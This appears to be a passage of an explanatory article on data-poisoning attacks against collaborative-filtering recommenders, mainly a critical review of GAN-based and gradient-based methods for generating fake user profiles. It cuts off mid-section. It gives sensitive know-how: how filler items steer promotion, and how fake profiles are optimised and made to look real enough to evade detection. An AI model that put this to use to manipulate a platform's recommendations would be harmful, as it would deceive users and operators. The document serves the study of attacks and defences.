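# Learned attacks on neural recommender systems: generated fake users and altered inputs

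## How a recommender learns from its users and what an attacker can change

A recommender system is software that selects a few films, products, songs or articles to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of other users. On most sites, anyone who opens an account can therefore add to the data used for other people's recommendations. A seller who wants a product shown more often can open some accounts, have them rate or click items in a chosen pattern, and wait for the operator to train the system on the enlarged data. Researchers call this shilling, profile injection or data poisoning. In the early 2000s they studied fake profiles designed by hand. More recently, they have trained machine-learning models to generate the profiles, or to alter the pictures, text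 and histories that an already trained recommender takes as input.

### The matrix and the ranked list

A recommender learns from a matrix with one row for each user and one column for each item. With explicit feedback, the filled cells hold opinions that users chose to give, such as ratings of one to five stars. With implicit feedback, a cell holds 1 if the user clicked, bought or watched the item and 0 otherwise. Implicit feedback is poor evidence of taste because, as He, Nie and colleagues (2017) point out in *Neural Collaborative Filtering*, a 1 does not mean that the user liked the item, and a 0 may only mean that the user never came across it. It is still much more common than explicit feedback in working systems, according to Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*.

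On a site with star ratings, an attacker can use a fake account to give a rival's product one star. If the site records only clicks, fake accounts can't give negative feedback, so an attacker who wants to push an item down has to do it indirectly, by changing which other items are clicked alongside it.

The recommender uses the matrix to compute a score for every user and item, sorts the items each user has not yet tried, and shows the K highest, called the top-K list. Ranks below this list matter little. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) found from the search logs of MovieLens, their group's film-recommendation site, that the median user stopped within the first 40 films. An attack that lifts a film from 500th place to 300th would therefore have little effect on what users see.

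For that reason most experiments report the hit ratio, written HR@K. It is the share of real users who find the target item, the one the attacker cares about, among their top K recommendations:

$$\mathrm{HR@}K=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbf{1}\big[\,t\in \mathrm{Top}_K(u)\,\big]$$

Here $U$ is the set of real users, $t$ is the target item, and the bracket is 1 if $t$ is on the user's list and 0 otherwise. An HR@10 of 0.05 means one real user in twenty sees the target in a list of ten. When an attack has several targets, some papers count a user as a hit if any of them appears. Older papers often report prediction shift instead, which is the average change in the target's predicted rating and can be large even if the lists don't change.

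### Five families of model

Matrix factorisation gives every user $u$ a short vector $p_u$ and every item $i$ a vector $q_i$ of the same length, and takes their inner product $p_u^\top q_i$ as the score. The entries of the vectors are called factors. Nobody assigns them a meaning; training finds whatever values reproduce the matrix best. The version that recurs in attack research is weighted regularised matrix factorisation, or WRMF, which fits implicit data by minimising

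$$\sum_{u,i} w_{ui}\,(x_{ui}-p_u^\top q_i)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\|p_u\|^2+\sum_i\|q_i\|^2\Big)$$

where $x_{ui}$ is the 1 or 0 in the matrix. The weight $w_{ui}$ makes a click count for more than an empty cell (Tang and colleagues give 2 and 1 as an example), and the term with $\lambda$, the regularisation, keeps the vectors short. Training alternates. With the item vectors fixed, finding each user's vector is an ordinary linear regression; then the users stay fixed and the items move. The method dates from the 2000s, but it is no straw man. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, went back to four benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported poor results for it. After careful tuning by hand it beat every other published method on at least half of the comparisons.

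Neural collaborative filtering replaces the inner product with a neural network that learns how to combine the user and item vectors. In NeuMF, the best-known model of this kind, one branch multiplies the vectors entry by entry and the other passes them through several layers. The model merges the branches' outputs to estimate how likely the user is to interact with the item. It trains by distinguishing real clicks from randomly sampled empty cells.

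An autoencoder takes in a user's whole row, compresses it to a few numbers and expands those into a prediction for every item, instead of storing a vector for each user. The standard example is Mult-VAE, from *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018). Its outputs are probabilities that sum to 1 over the catalogue, so a target item can gain probability only if other items lose it. A fake account can change what an autoencoder recommends to real users only by shifting the network weights that all users share.

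Graph models treat users and items as points and each click as a line between them. Attack papers most often use *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020). Each point starts with a learned vector. In every layer, the model replaces that vector with a weighted sum of the neighbours' vectors. It then averages each point's vectors over the layers and takes inner products as before. The weight on a line between a user with $n_u$ clicks and an item with $n_i$ clicks is $1/\sqrt{n_u n_i}$. A fake click adds a line to the graph and can affect points several steps away, but the more items an account clicks on, the less weight each of its lines has.

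Neighbourhood methods are the oldest family and need no training in the usual sense. A user-based method finds the users whose rows of ratings are most like yours and recommends what they liked. An item-based method predicts your rating of an item from your ratings of items with similar columns. The two are very different targets for an attacker, because a fake account fills a complete row, and so can look exactly like a user's nearest neighbour, but adds only one cell to each column that an item-based method compares.

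### One fake user, worked through

The smallest useful example is a WRMF model with a single factor, all weights equal to 1 and $\lambda=1$. It has three real users, each with a factor of 1. Item A has a factor of 1, so the model gives it a high score for these users. Item B has a factor of −1, so it gets a low score. The target item T, which nobody has clicked, has a factor of 0.

An attacker now adds one fake user who clicks T and A. With the items fixed, the regression for the fake user's factor $f$ is the sum of the factors of the clicked items, divided by the sum of all the squared item factors plus $\lambda$:

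$$f=\frac{1+0}{1^2+(-1)^2+0^2+1}=\frac{1}{3}$$

The click on T adds nothing to the numerator, because T's factor is still zero. Item A alone has placed the fake user on the same side as the real ones. Next the users stay fixed and T moves:

$$q_T=\frac{1/3}{3+1/9+1}\approx 0.081$$

The 3 in the denominator comes from the three real users, whose empty cells for T lower its factor. For each of these users, the score for T has risen from 0 to 0.081.

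If the fake user clicks T and B instead, $f$ is −1/3 and T's factor becomes −0.081, so clicking on T demotes it. If the fake user clicks T, A and B, then A and B cancel, $f$ is 0 and the click on T has no effect. The fake user clicks T in all three cases, so the other items in the profile, which the literature calls filler items, determine whether T is promoted or demoted.

Ten copies of the first profile give $(10/3)/(3+10/9+1)$, or about 0.65. That is eight times the effect of one copy, not ten, since each fake user also enlarges the denominator. Eighteen copies would bring T level with A. All this holds for real users with factor 1; a real user with factor −1 would see T fall as the others saw it rise, so an attacker has to decide whose lists matter. (The figures describe one pass of the alternating updates. Full training would go on to adjust A, B and the real users as well.)

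With two possible fillers, an attacker can find the best profile by trying all four combinations. A real catalogue has thousands of items, and Tang and colleagues put the number of possible sets of fake click profiles at 2^(number of fake users × number of items). That is far too many to try, so researchers have looked for better search methods, especially ones that follow gradients through a retrained copy of the recommender.

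### What the attacker wants, knows and can spend

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and means. Most work on recommenders assumes a targeted goal, which is to promote ("push") or demote ("nuke") particular items. The alternative is to spoil the recommendations for everyone, a goal that *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes mainly to competing platforms.

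Papers are hardest to compare on what they assume the attacker knows. They usually label attacks white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they define these terms differently. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the structure and parameters of the victim model, the recommender under attack. A grey-box attacker knows the algorithm but not its parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Under those definitions, an attacker who has the victim's entire click matrix is still black-box if the model is secret. Other authors call that attacker grey-box and reserve "black-box" for someone who can see only the recommendations. It is safer to ask separately whether the attacker has the data, knows the model and can observe its output.

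Tang and colleagues assume the first of these and treat the second as optional. Their attacker collects the training data, trains a surrogate model on it, and creates fake users that work against the surrogate, hoping they will also work against the victim. Tang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that Amazon product reviews, Twitter follower lists and Quora upvotes are public. This is reasonable for reviews and follows, but much less convincing for purchases and viewing histories, which sites do not publish and which make up much of the implicit data that real recommenders use.

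The attacker's budget has two parts: the number of fake profiles, usually given as a percentage of real users (attack size), and the number of items each one rates (profile size). In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues distinguish the effort of carrying out the attack (execution cost) from the effort of learning enough about the system to design the profiles (knowledge cost). Both take effort even when software enters the ratings. For instance, a site can limit how fast an account builds up a history, which favours a few short profiles over many long ones.

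Attacks also differ in when they act. A poisoning attack changes the data from which the victim learns, and takes effect once the operator next trains the model. A test-time attack changes only what the trained model reads. Tang and colleagues set test-time attacks aside, arguing that they would require breaking into real users' accounts. That is reasonable for a model that reads only click histories, but many recommenders also read an item's photograph or description, which the seller supplies legitimately and can change at any time. Terminology is inconsistent here too. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) classifies doctored images and text as poisoning.

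### The hand-designed profiles

In all the early attacks, the attacker created fake profiles that gave the target item the highest rating, or the lowest to demote it, and rated other items, called fillers, by a fixed rule. In the random attack, fillers get random ratings centred on the site-wide average rating. In the average attack, each filler gets a rating near that item's own average, so the profile's ratings are closer to those of real users. The attacker needs to know these item averages, but many sites display them.

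Lam and Riedl tested both attacks on MovieLens data with 7,463 users, 3,404 films and almost a million ratings. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, each of whom rated every film, and tracked 22 target films. With a user-based neighbourhood method, each user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 target films before the attack. Adding 100 average-attack profiles raised that figure about nineteen-fold. Hand-designed attacks could therefore work, although later papers sometimes imply that they never did.

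The attacks worked far less well against an item-based method. The best promotion attack roughly tripled the average number of target films per list from a baseline of 0.24, which still left less than one. Adding 100 random profiles that gave the targets the lowest possible rating had the opposite of the intended effect and made them appear more than three times as often, which Lam and Riedl could not explain. An attacker who follows a fixed rule cannot notice such a reversal, because the rule includes no check of how the profiles affect the recommender.

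The bandwagon attack requires little knowledge, because anyone can look up which items are famous. Its fake profiles give top ratings to the target and to a handful of bestsellers. Since bestsellers attract a large share of all ratings, these profiles overlap with those of many real users. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, illustrates this with a toy table of book ratings in which a reader, Alice, has not yet rated the attacker's book. Before the attack, the genuine reader most similar to Alice had given the book the lowest score, but afterwards her closest match is a fake profile that gives it the highest. Mobasher and colleagues found that the bandwagon attack, like the average attack, does not work well against item-based methods. They had more success with their segmented attack, whose profiles give top ratings to the target and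 to items that one group of users is known to like, such as children's fantasy novels, and the lowest rating to everything else. This makes the target's column of ratings more similar to the columns for the items that group likes.

The one-factor model may explain why random fillers have so little effect outside the user-based setting. Like the fake user who clicked both A and B, a profile with fillers from across the catalogue has tastes that cancel out, so its click on the target doesn't promote the target to any particular group of users. Tang and colleagues object more generally that hand-designed profiles are never optimised directly for the attacker's goal, and that a design for one purpose is hard to adapt to another.

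The fake profiles were also conspicuous. Lam and Riedl did not try to disguise them, and each rated 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated about 134. Shorter profiles are less obvious, but those made from a single recipe still resemble one another more than real users' profiles do. Mehta and Nejdl (2009), in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*, used this similarity to separate fake from genuine profiles with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in which data vary. Their method needs no labelled examples of attacks, an advance on earlier detectors, which required a lot of training data and raised many false alarms, as Mehta (2007) noted in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*. An operator who watched only the recommender's accuracy would have missed Lam and Riedl's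 attacks, because none of them raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 of a star.

### Generative adversarial networks

If a fixed recipe gives fake users away, an obvious remedy is to learn from real users what a profile looks like. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is one way to do so. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014, and its first successes were with images. It consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an artificial example, and the discriminator $D$ receives real and artificial examples and outputs the probability that a given one is real. Training sets them against each other:

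$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator adjusts its weights to raise this quantity by giving high probabilities to real examples $x$ and low ones to the generator's output. The generator adjusts its weights to lower the same quantity. Ideally, training converges to a point where the discriminator can do no better than guess. For fake profiles, the real examples are rows of the user-by-item matrix, and the generator's output is a new row.

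That formula has no term for a target item, so a GAN trained this way generates accounts that look ordinary but don't promote any particular item. Using it for an attack requires adding a second objective, as Konstantina Christakopoulou and Arindam Banerjee did in 2019, and the two objectives can conflict.

A large body of work also uses GANs to improve recommendations rather than to create fake accounts. There the operator runs both networks, for example to generate plausible extra data where real clicks are scarce. Adversarial training, despite its similar name, is a different tool for operators. It disturbs the model's vectors during training, in whatever direction hurts the predictions most, so that the finished model is less sensitive to such disturbances. It is motivated by experiments like one that Cheng and colleagues describe, in which random and adversarial noise both made a matrix-factorisation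 recommender worse, and the adversarial noise did more damage.

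## The first learned attack: Christakopoulou and Banerjee

Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, attacked a recommender in two stages. They sampled 64 fake users from a trained GAN, then adjusted those users' ratings step by step to do as much damage as possible to the recommender, which they retrained at every step. Their preprint dates from September 2018, the same month as Christakopoulou's doctoral thesis, *Towards Recommendation Systems with Real-World Constraints* (2018), which includes nearly the same text as a chapter. *Adversarial Attacks on an Oblivious Recommender* (2019) followed at RecSys, the annual conference on recommender systems.

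Christakopoulou and Banerjee describe their preprint as the first work on machine-learned attacks against recommenders. That is true of attacks in which a neural network generates the profiles, but Bo Li and colleagues had already published an attack that optimises profiles, against matrix factorisation, in 2016. The preprint does not cite that attack, though *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems*, by Entezari and Papalexakis, groups the two together as attacks that use machine learning.

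### A game with one active player

Christakopoulou and Banerjee describe the attack as a game. The recommender picks its user vectors $U$ and item vectors $V$. The adversary picks a matrix $Z$ with a row for each fake user and a column for each item, where 0 means "not rated". The recommender minimises a loss $f_R$, its error on all the ratings in its data. The adversary minimises a loss $f_A$, which can be whatever the attacker wants to make small, such as a rival film's predicted score. The game is general-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, a recommender can reduce its own loss by fitting the fake ratings perfectly and still give the attacker the predictions they want. The game is also repeated, with the recommender refitting and the adversary revising $Z$ in each round.

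The recommender is "oblivious" because it treats every row as a genuine user. Its loss has no term for the chance that some users are fake, and its training doesn't change when fake users are added. Christakopoulou and Banerjee leave attack-resistant recommenders to future work.

An opponent who always responds in the same way is not much of a player, and the game does little work in the method itself. In the general statement, the adversary minimises $f_A$ against the recommender's current vectors. Taken literally, that leaves nothing to optimise: the predicted score is $p_u^\top q_i$, and if the vectors stay fixed, no choice of $Z$ can alter it. What the algorithm actually tries to solve is

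$$\min_Z\; f_A\big(U^*(Z),V^*(Z)\big),\qquad (U^*,V^*)=\arg\min_{U,V}\;\|[X;Z]-UV^\top\|^2+\lambda\|U\|^2+\lambda\|V\|^2$$

where $[X;Z]$ is the matrix of real ratings $X$ with the fake rows added underneath, and the error covers only the cells that hold a rating. The attacker moves first, knowing how the recommender will respond. Later papers drop the game and call this bi-level optimisation.

The attacker wants fake users that look real by reasonable measures, such as the distribution of their ratings, and that lower $f_A$. Christakopoulou and Banerjee considered training a GAN on a weighted sum of these two goals, as later attacks do, but chose the simpler approach of handling them one at a time.

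Christakopoulou and Banerjee assume a well-informed attacker, who has the complete matrix of real ratings, knows the form of the victim model and its loss function, and can refit the model on any fake users. The slides for the 2019 talk list one restriction, that the attacker can't evaluate the recommender's gradient. This is odd, because someone who has the data and can refit the model has a working copy that they can differentiate. Exact gradients soon replaced estimated ones for that reason, but in 2018 the restriction shaped the whole second stage.

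### Ratings as an image

For the first stage they used DCGAN, a GAN designed for images and built from convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small window over an image and applies the same weights at each position, which suits images because nearby pixels usually belong to the same object.

Christakopoulou and Banerjee arranged each user's list of ratings as a rectangular picture, with one pixel per film. The picture is 29 by 58 pixels for the 1,682 films in MovieLens 100K and 34 by 109 for the 3,706 films in MovieLens 1M. Each pixel's brightness is the user's rating of that film, rescaled from the range 0 to 5 to the range −1 to 1. The generator turns random numbers into such a picture through four convolutional layers with a window of 5 by 5 pixels. The discriminator also has four convolutional layers. Christakopoulou and Banerjee trained both networks for 100 passes through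 the data.

Two things about this encoding look wrong. First, pixels side by side represent films with consecutive catalogue numbers, and pixels one above the other represent films 58 numbers apart, so renumbering the films would change every user's picture without changing their tastes. Second, the encoding puts "not rated" at −1 and one star at −0.6, which makes an unrated film look slightly more disliked than a one-star film, whereas the recommender fits one-star ratings and ignores blanks.

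During training on MovieLens 1M, the generated samples changed from noise into something that looked like the pictures of real users' ratings. To measure the resemblance, Christakopoulou and Banerjee generated 700 fake users and compared them with the real ones. The two groups' item-by-item correlation matrices had similar top ten eigenvalues, which summarise the strongest patterns of films rated together. They also compared the distributions of real and fake ratings for each film, and the average distance between them fell to about zero by the end of training.

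### Estimating a gradient by retraining

The second stage starts from 64 of these profiles and lowers $f_A$ by gradient descent. The gradient measures how much a small change to each rating in $Z$ would raise or lower the attacker's loss. An attacker who can only refit the model and look at the result has to estimate the gradient from the loss values. This is called zeroth-order optimisation, and Christakopoulou and Banerjee took their version from bandit research, in which a learner observes only the reward of the action it tried.

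Write $f(Z)$ for the attacker's loss after retraining on $Z$. Move a short distance $\alpha$ in some direction $D$, where $D$ is a matrix of the same shape as $Z$. To a first approximation,

$$\frac{f(Z+\alpha D)-f(Z)}{\alpha}\;\approx\;\langle\nabla f(Z),D\rangle$$

where the right-hand side multiplies the two matrices cell by cell and adds up the products. Two retrainings thus give the slope of $f$ in one direction. Repeating this for every cell would give the entire gradient, but 64 profiles of 1,682 films have 107,648 cells, and each would need its own retraining.

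Christakopoulou and Banerjee instead used a handful of directions, which they took from the fake profiles themselves. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns, $Z=\sum_h\sigma_h\,a_h b_h^\top$. Here $a_h$ gives each fake user's share in pattern $h$, $b_h$ gives each film's share, and $\sigma_h$ is the pattern's strength. The attack uses the $K$ strongest patterns, $D_h=a_h b_h^\top$, as its directions, and estimates the gradient as

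$$\widehat{\nabla} f(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{h=1}^{K}\big(f(Z+\alpha D_h)-f(Z)\big)\,D_h$$

This takes $K+1$ retrainings: one at $Z$ and one for each direction. The patterns all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so for small $\alpha$ the sum is the part of the true gradient that lies along those $K$ directions, with everything else missing. (*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, a 2022 survey, describes the step as trying several small changes and adopting one that lowers the loss. The preprint's formula adds up all $K$ of them, weighted by their slopes.)

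The complete attack runs as follows:

1. Train the recommender on the real ratings.
2. Train the GAN on the same ratings and sample 64 fake users as the starting $Z$.
3. Find the $K$ strongest patterns in $Z$. Retrain the recommender on $Z$, and on $Z$ shifted along each pattern in turn, recording $f_A$ each time.
4. Combine the results into the gradient estimate and subtract $\eta$ times this estimate from $Z$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
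5. Cut any value below 0 or above 5 back to that limit, and return to step 3.

Attacks on one user's score for one film use $K=5$ and 21 rounds, which requires 126 retrainings. Each retraining is short because it starts from the vectors that the previous one reached and alternates between users and items only five times.

A small example shows how narrow the search is. Suppose two fake users each give four stars to films A and B and leave film C blank. Their rating matrix has a single pattern, with entries of ½ for A and B and 0 for C. With $\alpha=2$, the trial shift raises all four ratings to five stars. If retraining then lowers the target's score from 3.0 to 2.8, the slope is −0.1, and a step with $\eta=20$ adds 20 × 0.1 × ½ = 1 to each of the four ratings. Film C stays blank, even if rating it would help the attack, because the only pattern has a 0 for C.

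In general, the estimate consists of patterns already in $Z$, so each step changes only their strengths, from $\sigma_h$ to $\sigma_h-\eta c_h$, where $c_h$ is the measured slope. With $K=5$, the attacker adjusts five numbers. Clipping values to the range 0 to 5 distorts the patterns slightly, which slightly changes the directions available in the next round. The GAN also rarely outputs an exact zero for an unrated film, so the patterns can include small values for unrated films. But the method depends heavily on the GAN having initially produced useful combinations of films.

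The step sizes are another problem. Christakopoulou and Banerjee rounded the fake ratings to whole stars every time they evaluated $f_A$, so a tiny shift in $Z$ usually changes nothing, and the derivation's small $\alpha$ would give slopes of zero. They list 0.0001 as the default, but wherever they state a value for a particular experiment, it is 50 or more. A pattern of length 1 spread over 107,648 cells has entries of about 0.003, so an $\alpha$ of 50 typically shifts a rating by 0.15 of a star. In one experiment they used 500 and 1,000, which shift ratings by about 1.5 and 3 stars. At that size the formula compares two very different sets of fake users, so the result is only loosely a gradient.

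### Attacks on single films

The victim in all the experiments was a matrix factorisation model trained on star ratings. For attacks on single films, it had 40 factors and very weak regularisation ($\lambda=0.001$), and was trained for ten alternations before the attack began. The 64 fake users amounted to 6.8% of the 943 real users in MovieLens 100K.

The easiest task was to lower one user's predicted score for one film the user had not rated. Christakopoulou and Banerjee picked 70 films at random, with a random user for each, and ran the attack until the score dropped by a full star or the rounds ran out. The score fell by some amount in 68 of the 70 cases.

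They then chose users at random and attacked the film at the top of each user's list. The film lost first place for 134 of 135 users. In a separate run, they tried to push the film out of the top ten and succeeded for 53 of 55 users. They plot one of these cases, a user whose first recommendation was *A Little Princess*. The film was still first with the unaltered GAN profiles in the data, but it lost first place in round 17 and left the top ten in round 19.

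Lowering a film's average score over everyone who hadn't rated it was much harder. Of 29 randomly chosen films, 6 reached the goal of a one-star drop, 17 fell by less than that, and 6 did not fall at all. The average drop for *Mille bolle blu* reached only 0.2, because individual users' scores moved in different directions and the changes mostly cancelled out. The same would happen to users with opposite tastes in the previous section's one-factor model. To lower the score for everyone, the attacker needs a direction along which all the users' vectors have components of the same sign, and there may not be one.

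An attacker doesn't need to reach everyone, though, because most users would never have seen the film anyway. Christakopoulou and Banerjee therefore attacked only the user with the highest predicted score for a film, which produced what they call their main result. For *The Joy Luck Club*, the average drop was 0.48 among all users who had not rated the film, but 8 among the five with the highest predicted scores and more than 2 among the top 80. For the five users with the lowest predicted scores, the film rose by nearly 6. The attack also changed the targeted user's other recommendations. The films with the highest predicted scores for that user fell by more than 60, and those with the lowest rose by about 70.

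### Scores that move by sixty stars

The ratings run from 0 to 5, so for a score to drop by 60, the model must have predicted scores far outside that range before the attack, after it, or both. The settings make this plausible. With 40 factors for each of 943 users and 1,682 films, the model has 105,000 adjustable numbers, more than the 100,000 ratings in the dataset, and almost no regularisation. It can fit the ratings it was trained on while predicting nearly anything for the rest.

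That weakens the top-user result. Christakopoulou and Banerjee selected the "top" and "bottom" users by their scores before the attack. If a model's scores are very noisy, the highest ones are mostly those with the largest upward errors, and almost any disturbance will lower them and raise the lowest ones. This regression to the mean would produce the pattern they found without any skill on the attacker's part. They also report that, among the users whose vectors most resembled the target user's, greater similarity went with a larger drop in score ($r^2=0.74$). This isn't decisive either, because similar vectors give similar changes in score whatever moved the film's vector. Over all users, the relationship was negligible.

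Some of the change may also be due to extra training. The "before" scores came from a model trained for ten alternations. Each round of the attack added five more, so by round 21 the model had gone through over a hundred. The obvious control would have been to continue training for equally long with the original GAN profiles, or with random ones, and count how many films left the top ten. The preprint reports neither this control nor a comparison with the hand-designed attacks.

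It's also unclear how much the fake profiles changed. With $\eta=100$ and $\alpha=50$, a trial shift that moves the target score by one star leads to a step of length 2, or about 0.006 of a star per cell, and rounding would erase most of that. The steps could have been much larger if the scores changed by tens of stars. Either way, the 68 successes in 70 random pairs are the best evidence that the search moved scores in the intended direction, since those pairs were not selected for high scores and undirected changes should have raised about as many scores as they lowered.

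### Groups of films, and fake users who help

For attacks on groups of films, Christakopoulou and Banerjee used a better-trained victim, with 100 factors, a hundred times the regularisation and 100 alternations before the attack. They hid 10% of each user's real ratings from the recommender as a target set, on which the attacker could measure success, and another 10% as a test set that the attacker never saw. They ran the attack for 30 rounds and report the round that was best for the attacker.

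The effects were far smaller than sixty stars. The attack lowered the average predicted score most for the films that started with the highest scores, by 10.9%, or between 0.5 and 0.7 of a star. When Christakopoulou and Banerjee grouped the films by genre, the largest drop was 6.1%, for adventure films. When the goal was instead to make the predictions less accurate, the attack raised the error by up to 59.3%, but this was for films whose average error had been below half a star, so the increase was less than 0.3 of a star. It did not work on groups of films with fewer than four ratings.

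This victim differs from the first in several ways, and a group average is harder to move than a single score. Even so, the contrast suggests that much of the large effect in the single-film results came from a badly fitted model.

Christakopoulou and Banerjee also reversed the goal and looked for fake users who would improve the recommendations. These fake users raised the hit ratio on the target ratings for most age groups, especially the youngest, but the gains did not carry over to the test set. Reductions in prediction error for groups of films did carry over. In one experiment they tried to make the recommender equally accurate for women and men. The average error fell from 1.299 stars for women and 1.339 for men to 1.281 for both.

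Those errors are very large. On either MovieLens dataset, guessing four stars for every film would be off by only about 0.9 on average. Even the better-trained victim predicted hidden ratings less accurately than that, so an attack on it is weak evidence about any recommender that someone would deploy.

None of these experiments involved promoting an item, the goal most later papers study. The attacker used deep learning, but the recommender under attack was not a neural network. The method would in principle work on any model the attacker can retrain, since it needs only the resulting scores, but 126 retrainings take more computation as the model grows. The attacker always measured success on the same copy of the recommender that had guided the attack, so the experiments don't show whether the profiles would have worked on a different model, or even on the same one retrained from a new random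 start.

### How real the profiles looked

Throughout the attacks, the distance between fake and real users stayed "close to 0". To compute it, Christakopoulou and Banerjee took each film in turn and found the share of real users in each of six categories: not rated, and one to five stars. They did the same for the fake users. The total variation distance for that film is half the sum of the differences between the six shares,

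$$\mathrm{TVD}_j=\tfrac12\sum_{r=0}^{5}\big|P_j(r)-Q_j(r)\big|$$

and they averaged it over all films. They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between the same two distributions.

A set of fake users who rate nothing would also score close to 0. For each film, all of them would be in the "not rated" category, so the distance would be the share of real users who rated the film. Averaged over films, this is the share of the matrix that contains ratings. With the rating counts that Christakopoulou gives in the thesis, it is 100,000 / (943 × 1,682), or 0.063, for MovieLens 100K, and 0.045 for MovieLens 1M. On a graph that shares its vertical axis with predicted scores, the reader could hardly tell 0.06 from 0.

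The measure also misses how ratings of different films are related, because it compares one film at a time. Shuffling each film's ratings at random among the real users would give a distance of exactly zero, even though no user would have a coherent taste any more. The eigenvalue comparison does cover relationships between films, but Christakopoulou and Banerjee report it only for the GAN's raw output, before the second stage altered the ratings.

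The last step of each round cuts ratings back to the range 0 to 5. This guarantees only that the ratings are valid, although Christakopoulou and Banerjee present it as a way of keeping the fake distribution near the real one. An account that gives five stars to all 1,682 films would pass, and the method doesn't limit how many films a fake user rates.

In *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020) later applied the same measures to several attacks on MovieLens 100K. DCGAN profiles had a total variation distance of 0.113 from real users, about twice the 0.055 of the older average attack. The printed formula for this distance omits the factor of one half. If they computed it that way, empty profiles would score 0.126, only slightly worse than the DCGAN profiles. If they did halve the sum, empty profiles would score better than the DCGAN profiles.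 In both cases, the hand-designed profiles of the average attack were closer to real users than the DCGAN profiles, by the measure Christakopoulou and Banerjee had chosen to demonstrate realism.

### Later tests of the attack

Lin and colleagues also used DCGAN as a baseline for promoting films. They added 50 profiles to the training data of four recommenders, two based on factorisation and two on autoencoders. On MovieLens 100K, the target's HR@10 never exceeded 0.0013 after the DCGAN attack, but it reached 0.179 on one of the factorisation models after the average attack.

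The baseline, as Lin and colleagues describe it, is only half of the original method, so this result doesn't refute that method. The GAN generates the profiles, the attacker adds a top rating for the target, and no second stage follows. Some of the numbers are also hard to understand. For target films with at most one genuine rating, 50 random-attack profiles raised the predicted score on that factorisation model by 2.84. The same number of DCGAN profiles, which also gave the target the top rating, lowered it by 0.14. Fifty new five-star ratings should raise the predicted score of a film that almost nobody has rated. Lin and colleagues don't explain why they didn't, and the baseline may have had a fault.

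Entezari and Papalexakis ran both stages, with the goal changed to promotion. Without an attack, the target items' HR@10 on MovieLens 100K was 0.1432. With it, the figure was 0.1505. In a dataset of 943 users that is a gain of about seven people, small enough to be chance. The gradient-based attack of Tang and colleagues reached 0.1824 in the same comparison, a gain of about 37. This is the fairest outside test of the method, though it covers one dataset and gives no measure of how much the results vary between runs. (Their finding that a simple classifier can pick out fake users concerns only the profiles of Tang and colleagues.)

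Tang and colleagues criticized the 2019 paper for only estimating the gradient and for ignoring how the model's parameters change with retraining. The paper does only estimate the gradient, but the second criticism is hard to reconcile with the preprint, where the recommender is refit before every evaluation of the loss, so the measured differences include the effect of retraining. The measurement is crude, because each refit runs for only five alternations and the extra training adds its own change to the differences.

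The published version seems to have changed the method little. Its abstract describes the same game, the same zeroth-order approach and the same kind of victim, but puts more stress than the preprint on this being a poisoning attack. The slides cover three of the experiments: one user and one film, a film's average score, and the top user. They also call the game "min-max", a term normally used for zero-sum games, though the preprint says this game is not zero-sum.

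Later researchers kept the GAN to make fake users look real, but replaced most of the rest of the method. Lin and colleagues dropped the folded pictures and had their generator start from real users' ratings instead of random numbers. In *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) then built the attacker's goal into the GAN's training. They measured it on a surrogate model, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim model. Their generator outputs whole stars directly, which removes the rounding that had flattened the gradient in 2018. They also limited the number of items each fake user rates, because some shops accept ratings only from buyers of the product, so each extra rating costs the attacker money.

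## Optimising fake users against a local copy of the recommender

Christakopoulou and Banerjee retrained the recommender six times for each step of their attack, and learned the slope of the attacker's loss in only five directions. Because every step of training is differentiable, an attacker who can retrain a model can instead get the slope for every cell of every fake profile from one training run and one backward pass through it. Tang and colleagues used this idea in their 2020 attack, with a surrogate trained on the victim's click data.

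### The bi-level problem

Let $X$ be the matrix of real clicks, $\hat X$ the fake rows, and $\theta$ all the parameters of the surrogate (for matrix factorisation, the user and item vectors). Tang and colleagues pose the same two-level problem that Christakopoulou and Banerjee had tried to solve, but for any surrogate:

$$\min_{\hat X}\;L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\big[L_{\text{train}}(X,\theta)+L_{\text{train}}(\hat X,\theta)\big]$$

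The attacker computes the loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ on the surrogate after training it on real and fake clicks together. Changing a single fake click changes the trained parameters $\theta^*$, so the attacker must retrain the surrogate to evaluate the change. In their survey, Wang and colleagues use this two-level form as the general definition of a poisoning attack, for any recommender and data. A test-time attack has no inner problem because the parameters stay fixed.

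The attacker would like to maximise the hit ratio, but as a function of the fake profiles it is a staircase. A small change usually leaves every top-K list as it was, so the slope is zero. Tang and colleagues use a smooth substitute, where $r_{ui}$ is the surrogate's score for user $u$ and item $i$, and $t$ is the target:

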